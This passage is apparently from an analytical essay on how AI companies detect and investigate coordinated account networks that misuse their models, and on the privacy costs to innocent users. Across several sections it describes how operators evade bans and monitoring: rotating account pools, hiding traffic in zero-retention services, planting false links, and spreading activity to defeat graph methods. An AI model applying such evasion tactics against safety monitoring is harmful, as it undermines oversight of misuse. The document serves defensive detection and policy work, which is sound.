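*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the resulting cycle. An attack begins, Facebook detects it and prepares a response, and the response works until the attacker notices and changes method. For example, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines until Facebook filtered them. The phishers then disguised the text with punctuation and images, so Facebook turned to IP addresses, and the phishers had to route their messages through proxies and hijacked computers. Facebook aimed to respond sooner and to lengthen the time before attackers adapted, until attacks stopped being profitable.

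### How operators have reacted

Anthropic reports that when it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. If the fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests stayed the same, a classifier trained on the first pool would have recognised the second. Operators may replace accounts, which are cheap, more readily than they rewrite the software that controls them.

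Another operator ran a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partner services that retain no data, so part of the activity left no log to search. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and a safety team that saw only its own logs could have mistaken the resulting drop in biology requests for a successful ban.

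Operators also react to events other than bans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. A ranking program that had learned to associate a campaign with one model would have been out of date within a day of such a switch.

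These are only the returns that Anthropic noticed. If an operator came back unrecognised, with entirely new links, the ban would be counted as a success. The published cases therefore show that operators can react within days, but not how often they do.

### When accounts stop sharing links

Social network researchers have long studied *Sybils*, fake accounts that one person creates in large numbers. Several detection methods assume that an attacker can freely link fake accounts to one another but can gain few links to real users, who tend to refuse requests from strangers. The fake accounts should then form a dense group with few links to everyone else. *SybilBlind* (2018) treats this assumption as equivalent to homophily and cites evidence that it held on the social network Tuenti.

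Looking for tightly linked groups of fake accounts failed on Renren, then the largest social network in China. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had banned. Only 20% were friends with another fake account. The largest connected group had 63,541 members, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to real users, or about 73 for each link within the group. Most of the links within the group seemed to be accidental, because the attackers' software sought out popular users and some of those happened to be fake too.

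Real users accepted only 26% of the friend requests that fake accounts sent, compared with 79% of those from ordinary accounts. But a fake account can still gain many friends by sending enough requests.

The behaviour their work required exposed the fake accounts. They sent requests quickly, had most of them refused, and befriended people who didn't know one another. Simple thresholds on these three measures identified 98.7% of 1,000 fake accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 real ones. Renren used an adaptive version to find and ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. Across Renren's 120 million users, a 0.5% error rate would wrongly flag 600,000.

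Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, still consider a fake account's position among real ones hard to manipulate, because real users have to accept its links. Conversation logs lack this protection. An operator can give two accounts different payment cards without another user's approval, and is limited mainly by cost.

A link that operators learn to avoid becomes rarer but remains useful. In the earlier example, 30% of pairs with the same operator shared a card, and a shared card multiplied the odds of a shared operator by 30,000. If operators cut that 30% to 1%, a shared card would still multiply the odds by 1,000, but it would be missing from 99% of the pairs the team wants to find. The company should therefore keep checking for old links while it looks for new ones.

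### Why reused accounts are easier to find

An operator who avoids every visible link still has to use the accounts for something. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, start from the combined effect of a campaign and look at accounts only afterwards. For each product and period, their method measures how far the spread of customer ratings differs from the product's past ratings. It subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce and calls the result *d*, which can be negative. Each account's score is then:

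sum over all periods of (number of the account's ratings in the period × *d* for that period)

An account scores highly if it keeps turning up where the ratings are distorted.

The researchers tested this on real Amazon reviews. In selected blocks of 30 reviews, they changed six ratings to five stars and attributed them to invented accounts. They kept the false ratings the same and varied only how many accounts posted them. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for ranking the invented accounts against other reviewers from the same blocks.

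| Ratings per invented account | AUC of the distortion score | AUC of a plain count of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

An account used once receives a single value of *d*, the same one as the 24 other reviewers in its block, so *d* can't distinguish it from them, however clear the distortion is. If the invented account is used more, it receives a value from each distorted block, while an ordinary reviewer mostly rates products that nobody has manipulated. Each value is weak evidence, since *d* moved in the expected direction in only 64% of the manipulated blocks. But over *r* uses, the expected total grows in proportion to *r*, while its random variation grows only in proportion to about √*r*.

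The plain count did better in this test because few real reviewers appeared in several of the selected blocks. To remove that advantage, the researchers gave each invented account a twin with an identical history in unmanipulated versions of the same blocks. Counting then scored exactly 0.5, and the distortion score reached 0.744 with eight uses per account. If the values of *d* were independent and roughly normally distributed, reaching 0.9 would take about 31 uses per account.

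The method also needs undistorted periods for comparison. In a simulation where a campaign was active 70% of the time, the AUC was 0.994. When the campaign never paused, the AUC fell to 0.507, because ordinary accounts were just as likely as the campaign's accounts to appear in distorted periods. The distortion was still visible, so a team would have known that something was wrong but not which accounts to read.

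A company could instead compare the mix of tasks in each hour with the usual mix, since AI logs have no star ratings. A surge in requests to grade answers would raise the scores of the accounts active at the time, and accounts active in repeated surges would score highest. New products and school deadlines also cause surges, so a high score would justify reading an account but wouldn't prove misuse.

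Guo and colleagues exclude single-use accounts from their claims, but such accounts are expensive at scale. Suppose an operator wants a million responses and each new account costs $2. If each account makes 860 requests, roughly the average for Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day, the operator needs about 1,160 accounts, which cost about $2,300 and each leave a long history. If each account makes only one request, the operator needs a million accounts, which cost $2 million. Those accounts would also be easy to find by chance. On a service with 10 million accounts, they would be a tenth of the total, so a team that read 50 random accounts each day would open about five of them.

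### Misuse hidden among ordinary traffic

The mixed traffic of proxy services can defeat any similarity measure that divides by an account's total activity. In the earlier SynchroTrap example, two accounts had 20 logins each, 15 of which matched, for a similarity of 0.6. If each account also had 80 unrelated logins, the similarity would fall to 15/185, or 0.08, even though the 15 matches would be just as suspicious. Cosine similarity has the same weakness.

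Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a measure that such padding can't lower. Their method looks for fraud in a graph that connects users to objects, such as reviewers to products. A group's score is:

sum of the weights of the links inside the group / number of users and objects in the group

A link to an object with *d* links in total has a weight of 1/ln(*d* + 5), so links to popular objects count for less. If fraudulent users also review honest products, those links fall outside the group and don't change its score. This works because the weight depends on the object's popularity. If it depended on the user's activity, fraudsters could lower their score by adding ordinary reviews.

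The program starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the user or object that contributes least, and returns the highest-scoring group it passed on the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group scores at least half as much as the best one in the graph. It follows that a fraudulent group with *m* users and *n* objects is certain to score too highly to stay hidden if it contains more links than:

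2 × (*m* + *n*) × *g* × ln(*m*/*λ* + 5)

Here *g* is the score of the group the program returned, and *λ* is the smallest share of its links that any fraudulent object gets from the fraudsters. On a graph of TripAdvisor reviews, 50 fraudulent users who reviewed between 100 and 1,000 products could hide only if they had made fewer than 2% of the possible links. With 100 products, that is fewer than two reviews per user.

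The researchers added 200 fraudulent users and 200 fraudulent products to a sample of Amazon reviews. Once the fraudsters had made at least 4% of the possible links, FRAUDAR's F-measure (an average of precision and recall) was above 0.95. This held whether the fraudsters used no camouflage, random camouflage, camouflage aimed at popular products, or hijacked accounts with real histories. Results were similar when honest users also reviewed the fraudulent products. On a Twitter graph from 2009, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that followed a group of 4,313, with 68% of the possible links present. In a sample checked by hand, 57% of the followers appeared fraudulent or had been deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts of similar popularity.

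The guarantee doesn't carry over easily to AI accounts. A seller of fake followers has to make many accounts follow the same customer, because that is what the customer pays for. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on Weibo in which 3 million accounts followed just 20 others. An operator who misuses a model doesn't need accounts to share a payment card or a network exit. The same paper finds that FRAUDAR becomes vulnerable when fraudsters spread their activity more loosely.

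FRAUDAR's guarantee also may not cover a group of accounts that the method would find in practice. Suppose a company records a card, a network exit and a prompt template for each account, and leaves out any that only one account has. Ordinary customers each have their own card, 1,000 of them share each exit, and 100,000 share each template. The whole graph then scores about 0.23. An operator's 5,000 accounts with one card, one exit and one template of their own score 0.35, so FRAUDAR would pick them out. But the guarantee requires nearly four shared traits per account (2 × 0.23 × ln 5,005), and these accounts have three. Recording more traits would help only if ordinary customers seldom shared them.

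The task may be the closest match to the fraudsters' customer. Operators trying to extract one narrow ability have to send many requests that exercise it, whatever accounts they use. A graph that connects accounts to narrow tasks would therefore be harder to evade than one that connects accounts to payment cards.

A fixed assumption about how operators hide can also fail. *CAMERA* (2026) compares methods for finding fraudulent users without labels. Some methods removed links between dissimilar users, on the assumption that fraudsters had added those links as camouflage. These methods did well on Reddit data but poorly on other data, such as Instagram's. A method that learned which kind of evidence to rely on did better on most datasets. A company could do something similar by keeping several rankings, each based on different evidence, and regularly checking which ones still lead to confirmed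 cases.

### False links

Operators could also create misleading links. Some would waste the team's reading time on harmless accounts, and others could connect a network to innocent customers.

Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, measured how much damage a few planted items can do. They used single-linkage clustering, which joins two groups if their closest members are close enough, and assumed an attacker who knew the data and the algorithm. Adding 25 planted samples to 475 samples of malicious software raised the number of clusters from about nine to between 20 and 25. About two planted images raised the number of clusters in a set of 990 images of handwritten digits from three to 100, the most the program allowed. Planting items at random had no effect on either collection, because the program put each planted item in its own cluster.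 Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) showed that Malheur, an open-source tool for clustering malicious software, was also vulnerable to a very small share of planted samples.

A company's clusters might not break up in this way, because the program in these tests chose the number of clusters again after each addition. With a fixed threshold like SynchroTrap's, adding accounts can join two clusters but can't split one, unless the new accounts also change how similar the existing ones are. The main risk is then that a network of forty accounts merges with, say, the 200 employees of an unrelated firm.

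Biggio and colleagues suggest that methods based on averages may resist planted items better, though they didn't test this. The example has 8,000 pairs of one network account and one employee. Single linkage needs only one of those pairs to be similar, while a rule that required a tenth of them would need 800. But the stricter rule would miss some real connections, such as two teams that work for one operator and share a single card. The company could use single linkage to suggest accounts to read and the stricter rule to decide which accounts belong together.

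Shared addresses and devices can also create false links without any deception, which *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) calls *passive camouflage*. A stolen API key has a similar effect, because it links the attacker's requests to the customer it was stolen from. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use keys stolen from legitimate companies, and in one case an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

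A team can limit the time it loses to false links by testing each link on a small sample. Suppose 30% of the accounts found through a real link are relevant. If the team reads ten of them at random, the chance that all ten will be harmless is only about 3% (0.7<sup>10</sup>), so it can drop a link after ten harmless accounts and rarely lose a good lead. Fifty false links would still use up a day's 500 reads, so the company also needs to keep its measurements of each kind of link's reliability up to date.

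### How a ranking program narrows its own view

The labels that train a ranking program come mostly from accounts the program chose, and the resulting bias can grow when the program uses those labels to choose again. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note a similar problem in research, where labels based on platforms' takedowns are biased towards what the platforms already detect.

Suppose a team makes 500 reads a week, half on accounts with shared cards and half on other accounts. It finds misuse in 20% of the first group's reads and 10% of the second's, which gives 50 cases and 25. The next week, the program divides the reads in proportion to those cases, with 333 going to accounts with shared cards and 167 to the rest. The team now finds about 67 cases in the first group and 17 in the second, a ratio of four to one, and the ratio doubles every week. After ten weeks, less than one read in 500 goes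 to accounts without shared cards, although the team would still find misuse in 10% of those reads.

If operators then stop sharing cards, the team will find far fewer of them. It has almost no recent labels from accounts that didn't share cards, so it can't tell whether the operators have left or changed their methods. Retraining on recent data makes this worse, because a program that drops labels after three months will eventually have no examples of the networks it stopped reading about.

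The company can correct much of the bias if it records how likely each relevant item was to be found and weights each find by one divided by that probability. In the earlier example, investigators caught 80% of the 50 clusters with a shared card and 10% of the 50 without. Each of the 40 finds with a card counts as 1.25 and each of the five without counts as 10, which restores the true totals of 50 and 50. The correction only works if every item has some chance of being read. Under a greedy policy most items have no chance, so weighting can't account for them.

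### What random reads can find

Choosing a small share of reads at random gives every account a chance of being read, however the ranking program scores it. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of them in one network, and the team picks 50 accounts a day at random. Each pick has a 0.05% chance of being in the network, so the team reads one of the network's accounts about once every 40 days. The chance of reading none is 37% over the first 40 days and 5% over the first 120.

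If the team reads only from the 500,000 newest accounts and the whole network is among them, each read has a 1% chance of landing on a network account, and the team finds one about every two days. If the operator uses only older accounts, the team never finds the network. The next table shows how reading a mixture of new and older accounts protects against a wrong guess.

| Where the network is | 50 reads across all accounts | 50 reads among the newest | 25 across all, 25 among the newest |
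|---|---|---|---|
| among the newest 500,000 | 40 days | 2 days | 4 days |
| among older accounts | 40 days | never | 80 days |

These figures assume that the reader recognises the misuse. If one account in two gave itself away, every waiting time would double.

Fifty random reads a day are a tenth of the team's daily 500. If the team read 50 flagged conversations instead, it would find about 0.45 relevant ones a day, or 18 in 40 days. It finds fewer by reading at random, but random reads can lead it to a network of 5,000 accounts that the classifier had missed.

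Random reads are of little use against small operations. At 50 reads a day, a team would come across a group of 16 accounts about once every 34 years, or once every 625 days if it drew only from the newest accounts and the group was among them. To find such groups, it has to rely on tips and unusual conversations. The strength of random reading is that it doesn't depend on any trait operators could disguise. They can lower the chance that one of their accounts is read only by using fewer accounts, which means doing less or using each account more.

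### When to ban

If the company bans each account as soon as it finds it, the operator can compare the banned accounts with those still active and work out how the company detected them. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend obscuring the response. In their example, a suspected phisher can still see the messages they send, but the intended victims can't.

A company can also wait and ban a whole network at once. Suppose a team can identify 500 accounts a day in a network of 5,000 by following a shared trait. If it bans them as it finds them, and the operator changes the trait after two days, 4,000 accounts survive. At 50 random reads a day, the team will take about 50 days to find one of the survivors. By then, the total misuse is about 210,000 account-days (one account active for one day). If the team instead waits ten days and then bans all 5,000, the total is 50,000. Waiting is better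 here if early bans would leave the surviving accounts hidden for more than about ten days.

The operator may open new accounts, as Alibaba did, which makes the joint ban less effective. Anthropic partly addresses this by attributing a network to an organisation before acting, so that it can look for the same organisation behind the replacement accounts. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, which let it observe how the traffic changed after the model release.

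Waiting is hard to justify when an operation does serious harm every day. A fraud network could take money from thousands of people in the ten days. Stein and colleagues put speed ahead of accuracy for fast-spreading attacks. They would rather have a 2% false-alarm rate today, with 1,000 users affected, than a 1% rate tomorrow, with 100,000 affected. Short of a ban, an AI company can immediately block the most dangerous requests or make the responses less useful to the operator. Claude, for example, now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full reasoning for training another model.

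### Raising the cost of new accounts

Stein and colleagues advise basing detection on the traits that are hardest for attackers to change, even if other traits predict better today. An operator can easily reword a prompt, but getting a new payment card, a verified identity or a year of ordinary use takes time or money. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types operators had exploited most often.

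Higher costs also encourage operators to reuse accounts, which gives the team a longer history to read. But higher costs make stolen accounts more attractive too. Attackers on Facebook valued hijacked accounts more than fake ones because other users already trusted them. They also used the hijacked accounts more carefully. A company that trusts old, verified accounts therefore has to watch for sudden changes in how people use them. Identity checks also burden honest customers, some of whom can't easily provide documents.

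### Making inspection unpredictable

Biggio and colleagues propose treating clustering as a game between the program and the attacker. The same idea applies to choosing what to read. In an *audit game*, an inspector who can't check everything chooses how often to check each place, knowing that the other side will respond. The inspector can reveal these frequencies but must keep secret which places will be checked each day.

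Suppose the operator of the 5,000-account network can put it among either the 500,000 newest accounts or the 9.5 million older ones. The team makes 50 random reads a day and uses a share *x* of them on the newest accounts. Its expected number of hits per day is 0.5*x* if the network is among those accounts and about 0.026 × (1 − *x*) if it is among the older ones. If both places are equally easy for the operator to use, the operator will choose the one with fewer expected hits, so the team does best by making the two numbers equal. They are equal when *x* is 5%, which is the newest accounts' share of all accounts. The team is then reading at random across the whole service and hits the network about once in 40 days wherever it is.

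The team can do better if one hiding place costs more. Suppose a hit costs the operator $100,000, because it exposes the network, and using older accounts costs an extra $5,000 a day. The operator's expected daily cost is:

- among the newest accounts: $50,000 × *x*
- among the older accounts: about $2,600 × (1 − *x*) + $5,000

The two are equal when *x* is about 14.5%. If the team gives the newest accounts slightly less than that share of its reads, the operator will prefer to hide there, and the team will come across the network about once every 14 days. The older accounts get most of the reads and are too expensive for the operator to be worth using. Making old accounts harder to buy has therefore cut the team's wait by almost two thirds with no extra reads.

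A real company would have to guess at the operator's costs. If older accounts cost nothing extra, the operator would use them, and the team would take about 44 days instead of 40. A wrong guess therefore does little harm here, but it would do far more if the team had put all 50 reads into the newest accounts. The same calculation could cover more hiding places, such as accounts on cloud platforms or in unusual languages, as long as the team keeps some chance of inspecting each one.

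## What protects innocent users from review by association?

A team that reads 50 random accounts a day opens about 18,000 in a year. In the earlier example, a network held 5,000 of a service's 10 million accounts, so about nine of the 18,000 would belong to the network and nearly all the rest to innocent people. Following links exposes fewer people to review but puts each of them under more suspicion, because reviewers open a linked account expecting to find misuse.

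Lawyers in a lawsuit also read a lot of innocent people's email, but a judge can limit the search and the opposing party can challenge it. Users of an AI model have less protection, partly because they don't know when someone is reading their logs.

### What courts have required

Each side in a US lawsuit searches its own files and can withhold privileged documents, such as advice from its lawyers. The cost of the search must also be proportionate to what is at stake.

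In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote what appears to be the first opinion approving TAR. The sex discrimination case involved about three million documents. The defendant agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it used to train the program, including the irrelevant ones. It also agreed to check a random sample of 2,399 documents that the program had rejected. It wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at a cost of about $200,000, but Peck refused to set a cut-off before seeing how many relevant documents it would leave out.

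Three years later, Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, treated as settled that courts would let a party use TAR on its own documents. Judges still disagreed about whether the other side could demand to see the training documents. Peck pointed to other checks, such as estimating recall and sampling the rejected documents, and warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, refused to make the city use TAR, although he considered it the better tool. The city's search had to be reasonable and proportionate, and the city might have to repeat it if the plaintiff later showed it was deficient.

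The most detailed check comes from a chicken price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018). Each party using technology-assisted review (TAR) had to draw three random samples: 500 documents that it had labelled relevant, 500 that its reviewers had labelled irrelevant and 2,000 that the program had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case then labelled all 3,000 without knowing which sample each came from. The opposing party received the results and any non-privileged relevant documents that the review had missed. Under the order, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the importance of the missed documents also counts.

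Courts don't always require so much disclosure. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes a case in which LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to make the final decisions about relevance. The plaintiffs asked for the tool's error rate, an estimate of what it had missed and the number of people checking it. The judge refused because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*, the order sets no precedent.

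These rulings mainly protect the party requesting documents from an incomplete search, and they offer less protection to the people who wrote the emails. Even privilege only keeps a document from the other side, since the owner's lawyers may have to read it to decide whether it is privileged.

Judges come closest to protecting people from review by association when they control whose files lawyers search. In the New York case, the plaintiff wanted the city to search the files of six people beyond the nine it had agreed to. Judge Peck started with the nine and required evidence before adding anyone else. The plaintiff said she had emailed a complaint to one of the six, a personnel employee. Peck would allow a targeted search of that employee's email if the complaint turned up in the plaintiff's own email. A safety team could similarly read only a few conversations when it has just a weak link,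 and search more widely if it finds something specific.

### What AI users can rely on

AI companies set their own limits on reading conversations. Anthropic restricts and records staff access to retained conversations with its most capable models, while OpenAI reserves the right to monitor content. Some business customers use services with *zero data retention*, which don't store their conversations, so nobody can read them later.

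But a company can change its own rules, and no opposing party checks whether it follows them. Users who are cleared after a reviewer reads their logs may never learn of the review, and so may not know to complain.

A banned user does find out, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals. But users can't easily contest a ban without knowing which link or conversation led to it, and a full explanation would show people coordinating misuse what to change. Tax authorities have the same problem, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps the details of how it selects people for audit confidential.

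The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of mistakes. If a company bans 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly, and only 50 of those users appeal and win, it will have reversed 0.5% of its bans even though 5% were wrong.

### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless conversations as misuse. If a link leads them to read 20 conversations from an innocent account instead of one, the chance of at least one wrong label rises from 1% to about 18%.

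If each account with such a label leads the team to ten more innocent accounts, and the team reads 20 conversations in each, it will wrongly suspect 1.8 of the ten on average. Each of those will lead to another ten, so the number of wrongly suspected accounts nearly doubles at each step. The table shows how different rules for following links would change this.

| What the team requires before following an account's links | New wrongly suspected accounts for each existing one |
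|---|---|
| one misuse label in 20 conversations | 1.8 |
| one misuse label in 5 conversations | 0.49 |
| two misuse labels in 20 conversations | 0.17 |
| one label in 20, confirmed by a second reader who repeats half of the first reader's mistakes | 0.95 |
| one label in 20, confirmed by a second reader who repeats a tenth of them | 0.20 |

If the number is below 1, the chain eventually dies out. At 0.49, one mistake leads to about two wrongly suspected accounts, including the first. At 0.95, it leads to about 22, so a second reader who shares many of the first reader's mistakes provides little protection. Stricter rules make the team slower to follow real links, especially when an operator's accounts contain mostly ordinary work.

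These figures assume that mistakes in different conversations are independent. If users share a template, as the job seekers described earlier did, there could be far more wrong labels. Knowing about the link may also make reviewers more suspicious. If it led them to wrongly label 3% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, the first figure in the table would rise from 1.8 to 4.6.

The team could reduce this effect by mixing linked accounts with random ones without telling reviewers which are which, much as Gilbert required for legal documents. Reviewers would record a first label from the conversation alone, then see the links and decide whether to change it. Almost all random accounts are innocent, so nearly every misuse label among them would be a mistake, and the team would also learn how often it mislabels innocent accounts. The rate is probably higher for innocent accounts with links,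 which tend to look more suspicious.

### What tax audits show about choosing whom to examine

The IRS also has to choose a few people to examine from a very large population. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS doesn't collect information about race. The figure is a range because the researchers had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods.

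Much of the racial gap in audit rates was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, and the gap remained among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

To investigate the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of selecting taxpayers for audit, using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Selecting for wrongly claimed credits picked Black claimants more often than others, while selecting for the largest total underpayment picked them less often, because the claimants with the most unreported business income were disproportionately not Black. Much of the disparity therefore came from the choice of selection target.

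An AI company must decide what its ranking program should count as a find. If it rewards the program for every account that evades a regional restriction, the program will probably send reviewers the accounts of many people who use a VPN for privacy. The company could check whether it reviews some groups of users more often than others, but it may need to collect or infer sensitive information about them to do so.

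Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether the IRS could find underpaid tax and estimate the total amount at the same time. Their simulation used random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result for every return. For each year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The table compares four ways of choosing the returns.

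| Method | Underpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate of average underpayment | Spread of the estimates (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| mostly the highest, with about 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| random, with better odds for higher predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
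| entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the bias by more than half. It also reduced the tax found by about 5%, although the differences among the first three methods were within the margin of uncertainty. The third method, which Henderson and colleagues designed, gives every return some chance of selection and corrects for the unequal odds, so its estimates are right on average, but any single estimate can be far off.

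A safety team would also get better estimates by selecting some reads at random, but this would burden innocent people more than random tax audits do. Nearly half of the random audits found at least $200 of underpaid tax, whereas if coordinated misuse accounts for one conversation in 100,000, almost every random read exposes an innocent user's conversation.

### Reading, checking identity and banning

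A team needs stronger evidence to ban an account than to read a few of its conversations, because a wrongful ban usually does more harm. If acting against an abusive account prevents a loss of *H*, and acting against an innocent one causes a loss of *C*, acting is worthwhile when the chance of abuse is above:

*C*/(*C* + *H*)

Suppose an abusive account does $1,000 of damage, and that reading its logs, checking the user's identity or banning it would each lead the company to stop it. If reading an innocent account does $10 of harm, the team should read when the chance of abuse is above 1%. If an identity check does an innocent user $100 of harm in lost time and privacy, the threshold is 9%. If a wrongful ban does $5,000 of harm, the threshold is 83%. Nobody can put such an exact dollar value on privacy. An account that helps to build a weapon could also do far more than $1,000 of damage,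 so each kind of misuse needs its own thresholds.

In the earlier example, two random accounts that shared a card and a network exit had a 5.7% chance of sharing an operator. If that were also the chance of abuse, it would justify reading the accounts' logs but not an identity check. When one account belonged to someone who misused ten accounts, the chance of a shared operator rose to 35%. On the same assumption, that would justify an identity check but not a ban.

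But an identity check can lead to a ban, because Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Suppose it checks 1,000 accounts with a 35% chance of abuse, all 350 abusive accounts fail, and a tenth of the innocent users can't or won't verify. It would ban 65 innocent users, or 16% of everyone it bans. If the chance of abuse were 5.7%, it would ban 94 innocent users, or 62% of the total. If a ban costs an innocent user $5,000, a one in ten risk of being banned raises the average cost of a check to that user from $100 to $600. The chance of abuse needed to justify a check then rises from 9% to 37.5%.

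Tax audits by mail carry a similar risk. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. According to Elzayn and colleagues, low-income households may have more trouble understanding the notice, finding the documents and getting expert help. An AI company could reduce wrongful bans by offering several ways to verify and having a person review the account of any user who fails before banning them.

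Identity checks also alert operators that the company suspects them, while reading their logs quietly does not. The checks may do little to identify misuse by someone using their real name, and the company must then protect the identity documents it collects.

A ban should depend on what the account did or who controls it. In one of Anthropic's cases, a freelance team used Claude to build software for attack drones that could select human targets. Anthropic found nine accounts associated with the team, eight of which the team used only for ordinary freelance work. If the same people controlled all nine, banning all nine accounts could be justified, because the team could otherwise move its weapons work to another account. But if one of the eight belonged to a colleague who knew nothing about the drones, banning it would punish that person for the association.

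Companies can also ban an account for a violation that is easier to prove than harmful intent. Anthropic investigated two toxin research projects that could have led to either medicines or weapons. It didn't claim that the scientists intended harm, but banned their accounts for evading its regional restrictions. However, a company that suspects a group of users could enforce a minor rule more strictly against them than against everyone else.

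### Should companies keep the conversations?

Anthropic argues that it can't identify misuse of advanced biology without some data retention. Its main example is the life-science platform described earlier, which used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic discovered the platform after its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed genetic changes to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform's developers also used accounts outside the zero-retention service, and investigators could examine those accounts.

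A classifier can block a dangerous request without storing it, but an investigator can't compare this week's requests with last month's without some record of both. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian buyer used Claude to buy goods for government and defence customers while avoiding European trade controls. The individual requests, such as price quotes and supplier searches, looked ordinary.

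The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It allows some processing to prevent fraud, but that a conversation might one day help an investigation is a weak reason to keep all of them. The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by machine, which could matter for automated bans.

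Stored conversations can leak, and courts or governments can demand them. They can also contain secrets of people who never chose to use the service. Moonshot secretly relayed customer requests to Claude. Anthropic found that in some of these requests, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company had revealed internal code and working passwords or keys from several companies. The engineer had no way of knowing that the data would reach Anthropic. Investigating Moonshot's accounts therefore meant looking at private material from people Moonshot had deceived.

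Deletion can also hurt a wrongly accused user. Without the conversation, the user may be unable to show that it was harmless, and an auditor can't check the reviewer's decision. A company could keep flagged conversations until any appeal ends and delete the others quickly, keeping only a short-lived record of their coded prompt templates and account links. That record would preserve some evidence of coordination, but it can still identify people, and it would miss campaigns whose accounts share neither templates nor links.

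Zero retention could also depend on who the customer is. A verified hospital has a good reason to want it, while an anonymous reseller poses a greater risk. Anthropic favours programs that use evidence about users' accounts and institutions to give trusted users access to advanced biology. But independent researchers and people at little-known institutions may find it harder to qualify.

### Checks that could reduce the harm

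Reviewers could read a summary before the full conversation. Anthropic's Clio already summarises conversations, and a similar program could leave out names, health details and legal advice unless they bear on the suspected misuse. If the summary showed an ordinary task, the reviewer could stop there. But a summary can make a harmless conversation sound suspicious or leave out the detail that explains it, so nobody should ban an account without reading the full conversation.

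An access log helps only if someone examines it. Each week, a supervisor could take a random sample of entries and ask what evidence the reviewer had before opening each account. If reviewers had to write down their reasons beforehand, the supervisor could tell whether a link had justified the search or the reviewer had justified it afterwards.

Outside auditors could adapt Gilbert's test to look for wrongful bans. They could mix 500 random banned accounts with 500 that reviewers had cleared, and have an independent expert judge each account without knowing what the reviewers had decided. If the expert judged ten of the banned accounts innocent, the estimated rate of wrongful bans would be 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 3.6%. For a company that had banned 40,000 accounts, that would mean about 800 wrongful bans, and possibly as many as 1,500. The audit would expose users' conversations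 to another reader, so the auditors would need strict confidentiality rules.

A more focused audit could look for mistakes caused by links. In an interview for Fast Forward Labs' *Active Learning in the Law* (2016), Grossman suggested checking 200 random documents that the program had ranked as likely relevant but reviewers had rejected. An AI company could do the reverse and check 200 banned accounts whose conversations had been rated harmless by a classifier that ignored links. These accounts are the most likely to have been wrongly banned by association.

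Such audits would have to be routine. In the LinkedIn case, the plaintiffs could look for gaps in the documents they received, but they couldn't identify a specific deficiency, as the judge required. AI users see neither the evidence against them nor the decisions about other accounts, so they would find it even harder to show that a company's review was unreliable.
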